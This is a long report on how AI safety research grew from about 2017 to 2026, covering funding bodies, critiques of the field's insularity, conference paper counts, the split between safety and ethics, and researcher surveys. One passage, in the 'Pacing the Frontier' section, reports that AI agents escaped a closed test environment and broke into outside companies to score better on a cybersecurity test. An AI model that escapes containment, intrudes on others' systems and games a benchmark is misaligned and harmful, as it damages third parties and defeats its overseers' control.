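The British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that nothing substantive had happened at the summit, which she regarded as marketing by governments that wanted to set the pace for everyone else.

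But it coincided with the creation of two public bodies that could hire alignment researchers. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had given £100 million earlier that year. The institute tests companies' models, sometimes before release, and does its own research. It has since recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at both companies.

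The American institute was much smaller. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for industry, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before release. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human preferences, became its head of AI safety.

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*), and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The new names reflected governments that cared more about crime, national security and economic growth. They are a poor guide to spending, though,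 because the British institute started its largest grant programme for alignment five months after it was renamed.

Academics in the United States could also apply to the National Science Foundation, a main source of public money for university computer science. In 2023 it opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Ahmed put such grant pools at about $20 million. That would not pay for training one leading model, but a professor could list the grant with her other federal awards, and her department would know how to value it.

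### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* introduced a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research on 30 July 2025. In the UK government's announcement, Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with contributions from governments, charities and companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also joined.

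According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first funding round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff chose 101 to develop into full proposals. Outside experts reviewed these, and 60 received funding. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing time and advice from the institute's researchers.

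The institute wanted people who had not worked on alignment before, and three of the projects give an idea of the range:

- **Economics.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. One of their subjects is memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which an employer cannot do with an employee, and this may offer new ways to shape its behaviour.
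- **Training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters. With the usual algorithms, nobody can predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Theirs should reach different solutions with known probabilities, and the team will check whether this helps to steer training towards better-behaved models.
- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the developers train the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue aims of its own.

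Some of the work funded by the institute's 60 grants would have counted as economics or applied mathematics under any other fund. The institute was partly paying for work from such fields, so 60 grants did not mean 60 new groups of alignment specialists.

The field's funders and researchers overlap. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. His organisation also received a grant, although separate reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The companies whose models need checking supplied part of the money. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams should test different assumptions. A researcher with a grant from a pooled fund is more independent than one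 employed by OpenAI, but not completely independent.

The AI Security Institute runs a separate programme for what it calls systemic safety. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that increasingly use AI, such as hospitals and financial markets. This research could be valuable even if every model did exactly what its developers intended.

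### Foundations and training programmes

Private donors spent more on the field than these public grant programmes. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, a news outlet that gets most of its money from Coefficient. The recipients include non-profits, universities and individual researchers.

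Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and working hours. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, rates causes by how important, solvable and neglected they are. For years AI safety rated well as a neglected cause because almost nobody worked on it. According to Transformer, the movement provides a small part of the world's spending on global health or animal welfare but dominates AI safety, partly because it arrived early.

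Relying on a few rich donors was risky. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, set up the FTX Future Fund, which paid for research, media projects and time off teaching for computer science professors. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but the field survived because it had other donors.

Some of the philanthropic money pays for training. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS, matches people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Transformer reports that its applications increased roughly twentyfold in three years and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. ARENA, which teaches the necessary engineering, relies on similar donors. These programmes let newcomers enter the field without a professor who already believed in it. Many people want such work, but the application figures don't show how many will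 find permanent jobs.

Attitudes at universities changed too. Naomi Saphra, who studies the internal workings of models at Harvard, said academics used to see alignment the way people see someone trying to convert them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Federal agencies remain less keen, according to Transformer, so researchers who want academic freedom but need money quickly often work for non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

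### Superalignment and the company teams

AI companies could offer very high salaries and direct access to the most advanced models, which none of these funders could match. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is roughly a fifth of what OpenAI pays its median technical employee.

The most ambitious company programme was OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, ran it with Jan Leike, who had helped lead the work on InstructGPT. They gave themselves four years to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and later offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

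The team's best-known experiment used existing models to try to imitate a person supervising a much more intelligent machine. The team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as weak as GPT-2, many of them wrong. GPT-4 usually performed better than the weaker model, but worse than if it had been trained on correct answers. The result was mildly encouraging, but the experiment did not involve deception, and a superhuman system might make mistakes or deceive its weaker supervisor in ways the supervisor could not notice.

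Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team about ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to new products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic to continue similar work. OpenAI assigned the remaining members to other groups and continued alignment research, but nothing protected the team's four-year plan once its leaders and the company disagreed about priorities.

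Working inside a company can also limit what a researcher may publish. A former OpenAI employee, quoted anonymously by Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. OpenAI may disagree with these recollections, but they suggest that a count of published papers could miss the most awkward findings.

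### Did a small community choose the questions?

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying AI safety in 2022, when the field was receiving money from Bankman-Fried. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had for years met people with these ideas and thought of them as a tightly knit group on the edge of academic life. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk, had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and methods of producing knowledge.

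They examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. They started with the FTX Future Fund and traced who received its money, what those people had studied and which books had drawn them in. In the typical path they describe, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, uses the community's careers advice and takes a job at an AI company. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, announced a companion project on how people work on alignment. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest.

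In her account, money helped spread the ideas to people who did not already hold them. Some professors took Future Fund grants as they would any other grant, without asking what the donor believed. She and her colleagues also found forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. She would like the field to disclose funding as researchers paid by the tobacco industry are expected to, and its leading figures to say what the world will have lost if they are wrong. Her main worry is that the time legislators spend on hypothetical catastrophes is time they can't spend on problems such as wrongful arrests caused by face recognition.

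Forum posts and grant records can show how ideas spread, but not how many researchers would have chosen other subjects without the money, which is the evidence required to support the stronger form of the critique. There is some evidence that funding influenced their choices, though. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, "misguided", and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and on grantmakers who share their views. Saphra and a co-author explained the subject's appeal in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

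Researchers also disagree about whose questions belong to the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's direction. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. This would include a study of wrongful arrests involving AI. They find that the definition doesn't fit well with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

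People inside the field answer partly by pointing to their disagreements. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. McLean also asked them about mistakes the community had made. Richard Ngo was harsher, attacking his own colleagues for speeding up AI. Pointing to such disagreements is a good reply to the claim that everyone thinks alike, but a weaker reply to the claim about money, because people can argue fiercely over how likely a takeover is while all receiving grants to study takeovers.

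Another defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI are like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to work with people he already knows, since he has to vet strangers. Both are sensible reasons for one person to stay within the network, but outsiders are the people most likely to notice a mistake that everyone in it shares. Krueger has reported that researchers outside universities also give less flattering reasons for avoiding the usual conferences. They say that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, that they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that nobody wants to write them.

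Transformer judges the field's insularity much as Ahmed does, although it depends on funding from the same foundation as much of the field. It cites researchers who compare current studies of scheming by AI systems with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. Those researchers want stricter evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously. Navaie's proposed code would address the same weakness by requiring independent verification, and nobody would have to change donors.

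One of the original arguments for funding AI safety, that it was neglected, had become harder to make by 2024. Ahmed pointed out that the field was no longer neglected because it had attracted so much money. Irving complained a year later that alignment was under-resourced, but he meant relative to how fast AI was advancing, so the two claims are compatible.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company also shut down the unreleased research model involved and restricted its researchers' access to it.

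A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from employees of these companies. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Few such employees had signed the 2023 pause letter.

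Several signers had also signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, and some had changed jobs since. Anca Dragan signed in 2023 as a Berkeley professor and in 2026 as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Sutskever signed in 2023 as OpenAI's chief scientist and in 2026 from his new company, Safe Superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed both statements.

The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. Each company would need some way to verify that the others had slowed down too. The signers were particularly worried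 about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Krueger told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand such a process over to a system that was not clearly aligned.

This makes the letter partly a request for research, since nobody yet knows how to check such an agreement reliably. OpenAI responded with a company statement, which Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The signatures show that by 2026 someone could publicly ask for the means to slow AI down and keep a senior job at a company building it. They don't show what the typical employee thinks, because the 1,324 people who signed were a self-selected group from companies that employ many thousands.

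In February the British government promised a second round of Alignment Project grants for the summer. But by August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

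## What counts of papers and researchers show, 2017–2026

The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 12,249 papers in 2025, too many to read and sort by hand. Two counts from 2026 used language models instead, and in both, safety's share of accepted papers rose from under 1% to more than 6% in about five years. In an older series of counts, which covers all AI research, safety's share is only 2%.

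### Safety at the main conferences

One of the 2026 counts covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general work on capabilities.

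| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety papers' share of all accepted papers rose about 25-fold. The share is a better measure than the number of safety papers, which grew more than a hundredfold, because the conferences were growing too. The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers rose from 101 to 370 while total acceptances rose by about a third. More than nine in ten of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2024 or later.

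The 2026 count of 999 papers covers only two conferences because NeurIPS has not taken place yet, but it already exceeds the 744 papers that all three accepted in 2025. Safety's share has been similar at the three conferences, so adding NeurIPS will raise the count but probably won't change the share much.

Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They come from ten conferences: the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics. Safety papers made up 0.5% of the total in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025.

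Silva's models classified the papers in two stages. First, a model sorted every paper and kept the doubtful cases along with the clear ones, which left 3,172 possible safety papers. Then a model judged whether safety was a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal of each paper. Removing the papers in which safety was a side note left 2,182.

To check these labels, Silva had a second model, from Google's Gemma family, repeat the work on samples. The models agreed 98% of the time in the first stage about whether to keep a paper. They agreed 85% of the time about whether the topic was central enough. That sounds high, but most candidates pass this test, so two models that usually answer yes will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

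κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if the models agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. On this test the models agreed 85% of the time and kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Another measure, which is less affected when most answers are the same, was 0.79. One of the study's two authors also read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about this, and agreed with the original model on 29.

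The totals could therefore be off by a fair amount. The trend is much more reliable, because errors could produce a 13-fold rise in share only if they changed enormously from year to year.

The two counts match closely in the years they share, but this is limited evidence that they are accurate, because they cover many of the same papers, rely on models from the same company and define safety in nearly the same way. Both also leave out sources such as workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much of safety research appears. They therefore measure how far the subject has entered mainstream machine learning better than they measure how much safety research exists.

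### The share of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. Its staff labelled a sample of articles as safety research or not, and used the labels to develop a program that classifies the rest. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles in English between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023, again about 2%.

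Safety articles more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. AI research as a whole more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety grew faster than the field overall. Giving safety's share of AI research as a single percentage for all six years hides most of that change.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2019–2024, and its figures suggest that safety articles made up a little under 3% of AI research in that period. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, so the total must be about 56,000. It also says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which puts all AI research at about 2 million articles. Because these inputs are rounded, the safety share could be anywhere from about 2.5% to just over 3%.

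ETO's figures on countries need more caution, because part of the decline in the American share comes from the data. That share was 40% for 2017–2022, 30% for 2018–2023 and 21% for 2019–2024. American output did grow more slowly than output elsewhere, rising 66% between 2019 and 2024 while China's rose 365%. But the count of American articles also fell between the last two datasets, from about 13,500 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829, even though the field had grown. ETO had meanwhile improved its records of where authors work, and some articles still have no such record.

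Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* presented ETO's first count as a sign that AI safety research was neglected. It conceded that 30,000 papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety existed before the Model T.

### Why the figures differ

The conferences' 8.3% is higher than the 2% in ETO's reports largely because it covers only 2026, while ETO averages over six years. Between 2019 and 2024, the three main conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were about safety. That share is lower than the estimate of nearly 3% from ETO's data for the same years.

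ETO's share is higher over the same period at least partly because its definition of safety is much broader. One paper that illustrates this is a benchmark that measures how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) identified it as influential among the 383 safety papers it reviewed, most of which were peer-reviewed.

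Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count this as safety research, and ETO very probably would too. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects", and lists noise and corruption in input data among its topics. There is a good case for including such work, since a self-driving car that can't read a blurred road sign may kill someone.

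The benchmark falls under reliability, not safety, by Silva's rules, which count work on a vision model's robustness as safety only if the model is general and highly capable. Silva set this limit because ordinary improvements in reliability would otherwise look like progress on safety, a problem that the 2024 paper *Safetywashing* had described. The three-conference count also has a separate class for reliability, which would probably include the benchmark.

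The definitions also disagree about bias. ETO counts a paper on a credit-scoring program that discriminates by race as safety research, but Silva counts it as ethics. ETO's rules also exclude research agendas, so a strict reading would leave out even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Silva measured how much the definition matters by comparing labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. The two studies shared 4,317 papers. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller labeled safety, Silva's first stage labeled only 27% safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers used "safe" in another sense, as in reinforcement learning methods that avoid risky actions. The studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller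 labeled ethics, so at least at these conferences, people seem to agree much more on what AI ethics is than on what AI safety is.

### Who wrote the new papers

By one estimate, organisations that work on AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, up from 300, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. The 2025 figures come from rough guesses at the staff of 70 technical and 45 other organisations, based on their websites.

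Such a list can easily count too many people or too few. This one includes one technical organisation twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It counts 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, though someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them fitted the description. But it lists only 50 technical staff at the British government's institute, which has recruited more than 100. It also leaves out anyone who works on safety in an ordinary university department without using the label, which an academic in the field thought was the largest error.

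The fivefold growth in policy and advocacy is particularly doubtful. The 2025 list includes about 290 policy and advocacy staff at organisations that already existed in 2022, nearly three times the 2022 estimate. These organisations may have hired very quickly, but the earlier estimate probably also missed some of them.

Even if the estimated growth in staff is roughly right, it was far too small to account for the growth in papers. Between 2022 and 2025 staff numbers rose less than threefold, while safety papers at the three main conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. Either these organisations began sending much more of their work to conferences, or most of the new papers came from outside them.

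For each safety paper in the three-conference count whose full text was available, software searched the first page and acknowledgements for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match to exclude papers that merely mentioned an organisation. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to at least one of these groups. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or about 16%. Papers with no such tie accounted for 800 of the 945-paper increase, or about 85%.

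This search missed perhaps a tenth of the ties, for example when an author thanked a mentor in an appendix. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only from 16% to about 17%. The list of organisations was broad and included Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 papers over the whole period, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, often as co-authors of work that someone else led. The training programme MATS led the most papers, with 48.

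Most safety research at conferences thus now comes from people outside the community that started it. Their names and employers don't show why they chose the subject. Some may worry about extinction, some may want more reliable chatbots, and some may work on safety because reviewers now accept papers about it.

### What the papers study

Most of the growth was in topics that researchers can study using existing language models. The table compares the largest topics and some of the smallest in the two counts from 2026.

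| Main topic | Three main conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 127 |
| Red teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
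| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| **All safety papers** | **2,328** | **2,182** |

Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training make up 60% of the papers at the three main conferences and 72% of those in Silva's count. The columns differ partly because the counts cover different years and conferences, and partly because they classify neighbouring topics differently. For example, an attack on a chatbot can count as red teaming or as a test of adversarial robustness.

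Silva points out that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, cover tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, control, or biological risk, although these are the dangers the field talks about most in public. At the three main conferences, 101 papers, or about 4%, cover the same topics.

These low counts may miss some research on catastrophic risks. Each paper is counted under only one main topic, so a study that looks inside a model for signs of lying may count as interpretability. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities also appears in reports that companies and testing organisations publish. A laboratory that finds its model can help someone make a weapon may have reasons not to describe the test in detail at a conference. Still, conference papers contain very little about scheming.

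Conversely, some of the papers counted may have little to do with severe risks. The three-conference count doesn't include ratings of each paper's relevance to extinction, because language models rated this poorly and people sometimes disagreed.

In Silva's count, research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about 33% in 2025. Research on attacking, testing and constraining them, including alignment training, rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical work that grew out of MIRI's 2014 agenda, fell from 18% to 0.6%. The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences changed little, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282.

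For the same reason, neither count describes the early years well. The three-conference count has adversarial robustness as the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, while Silva's has interpretability far ahead in 2020. With a few dozen papers a year, classifying a handful of borderline papers differently can change the order of topics.

### Safety overtakes ethics

Ethics research grew alongside safety research. Silva counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, while their share stayed between 5% and 7%. The largest subjects were fairness (42% of the ethics papers) and privacy (23%).

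In 2025 safety overtook ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. That lead of 69 is small, given that two models classified one candidate in seven differently, and a slightly different standard for when a topic is central could reverse it. Safety's lead is much more certain at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, where it had 1,255 papers to 836 for ethics. Over all six years, ethics still had nearly twice as many papers as safety.

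Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, but about two thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the technical conferences. Researchers in the two fields therefore often publish in the same places, though they write papers together much less often.

Roytburg and Miller measured this with papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers about other topics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 counts as pure safety and 0 as pure ethics. A paper that mentions red teaming, guardrails and gender bias has two safety keywords out of three, so it scores 0.67 and counts as mixed. They scored authors the same way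 and kept only the 4,564 with at least two papers.

The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that involved an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps lowers the figure for each camp but counts only once in the total. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 linked two safety researchers, 36 linked two ethics researchers and 17 linked one of each. The same-camp share is therefore 47 out of 64 for safety, 36 out of 53 for ethics and 83 out of 100 overall. If people chose their co-authors without regard to camp, about half of the collaborations would be within the same camp.

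These numbers cover only two groups, yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. The calculation seems to either omit these authors or assign each of them to one side, which makes the divide look cleaner than it is. A single keyword can make an author's record mixed, however, so the 51% figure doesn't mean that half of these researchers worked in both fields. Any two specialities will also show some separation, so a comparison with, say, computer vision and robotics would help show whether the split between safety and ethics is unusual.

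Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the link between the fields is fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors appear on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the way researchers collaborate in general, in which a few prolific people write papers with many others.

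Their measure of distance is similarly weak evidence that the camps are hard to reach from each other. Of the pairs with one person from each camp, 16.9% can reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0%. The finding that most people write with their own camp is well supported.

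### Present harms and the charge of distraction

Many ethics researchers object that attention to extinction risk takes money, talent and political effort away from addressing the harms AI is already doing, mostly to people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the Distraction Argument. They describe the result of this diversion as deferred justice, because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger.

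Silva's figures give this objection some support. Only 11.3% of the abstracts of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of those of ethics papers. The safety share hardly changed as the field grew, but it varies by topic, from 2% for interpretability to 22% for red teaming and 46% for outside audits. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, such as benchmark scores, about 1% study people, and 0.8% draw on a deployed system.

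The difference is partly due to the definitions. Silva defines ethics as research on harms that AI does to people and groups, so a high figure there is expected. The coding rule also doesn't count an abstract that mentions only a catastrophe as mentioning harm to people, so a paper motivated entirely by the risk of human extinction would fall among the 89%. But Silva also found that 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind, which the coding rule can't explain.

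Silva focuses mainly on race. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, Silva argues that Western thought lets one kind of person, the wealthy white man, stand for all of humanity, so a danger that would reach him counts as a catastrophe, while one that reaches only Black people counts as bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in the abstract and none names Black communities. Silva admits that classifying most work on social bias as ethics makes this result partly true by definition, so Silva also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found that only three describe racial harm in the language of safety.

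The most telling cases are harms caused by safety measures. Several papers found that toxicity filters, and training that makes models less toxic, work badly for speakers of African American English. A filter that blocks harmless messages because of the writer's dialect is not working properly, so this could easily count as a safety problem, but the papers present it as a question of ethics.

These counts don't show that safety took anything away from ethics. Accepted papers at Silva's ten conferences nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, and ethics papers nearly quadrupled. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, and ethics' share of papers at the technical conferences has fallen. But critics such as Shazeda Ahmed worry mainly about legislators' time, which paper counts can't measure.

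The bluntest reply from the safety side is that the dangers it worries about are bigger. Asked about surveillance in a 2023 interview that Silva quotes, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told another interviewer that AI replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

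This reply is only as strong as its estimate of the risk. Even a small reduction in the chance of extinction matters a great deal if that chance is substantial and research can lower it. But if the chance is tiny, or the research doesn't help, a researcher would do more good by fixing a hospital program that refers too few Black patients for extra care, as one widely used program did. Society can pay for both subjects, so the reply also doesn't establish which one the next researcher should study or the next grant should fund. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers had given a more conciliatory answer, that an aligned assistant would also do less everyday harm.

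Another reply, which Roytburg and Miller call the Scoping Argument, is that calls for justice or inclusion may be right but rarely specify what engineers should change in a model or its training. This is a fair complaint about some ethics research, but it applies less well to audits, which can identify the group a system fails and by how much. Some of the best remedies also aren't technical. For example, a city can stop using a face-recognition system that leads to wrongful arrests.

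Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reject the choice between the two subjects. They think tying AI safety to existential risk excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt that risk a reason to resist all safety measures. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. Their evidence is that the largest group of papers in their review dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. But they searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness. Their search also ended in November 2023, before most of the growth at the main conferences.

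Some methods already serve both fields. Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors could use interpretability tools to learn why a system treats groups differently, and that developers could test a model for both fairness and resistance to attacks with one benchmark. One of the eight safety papers that mention race, from NeurIPS 2024, similarly presents a method for looking inside image generators and applies it to their biases.

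## How researchers' and practitioners' views changed, 2013–2026

Surveys can measure whether researchers share the worry that AI might escape human control, which counts of papers and grants cannot. The longest record of researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Over that time, researchers came to expect human-level machines much sooner, and more of them wanted research on safety. Their typical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe stayed at about 5% until the latest survey.

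### Four surveys of people who publish AI papers

The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts also included authors from ICLR, two general AI conferences and a journal, and contacted about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. Its results came out in September 2026, so they reflect views from 21 months earlier.

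| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of a catastrophe | Human-level AI has a 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% on two questions, 10% on a third | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on a fourth | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

Human-level AI here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates and the 2024 results come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey. That survey received 2,052 replies, and AI Impacts removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

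The wording of the catastrophe questions affects what the answers mean. The 2016 survey asked how likely the long-run effect of human-level AI was to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a median answer of 5%, compared with 20% for "extremely good". Later surveys kept this question and added others about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 10% to one of the added questions may therefore be thinking mostly of a future in which people survive but no longer have power. AI Impacts acknowledges this in the *FAQ* on its methods, and says there is some evidence that respondents assign only a small part of the total probability to literal extinction.

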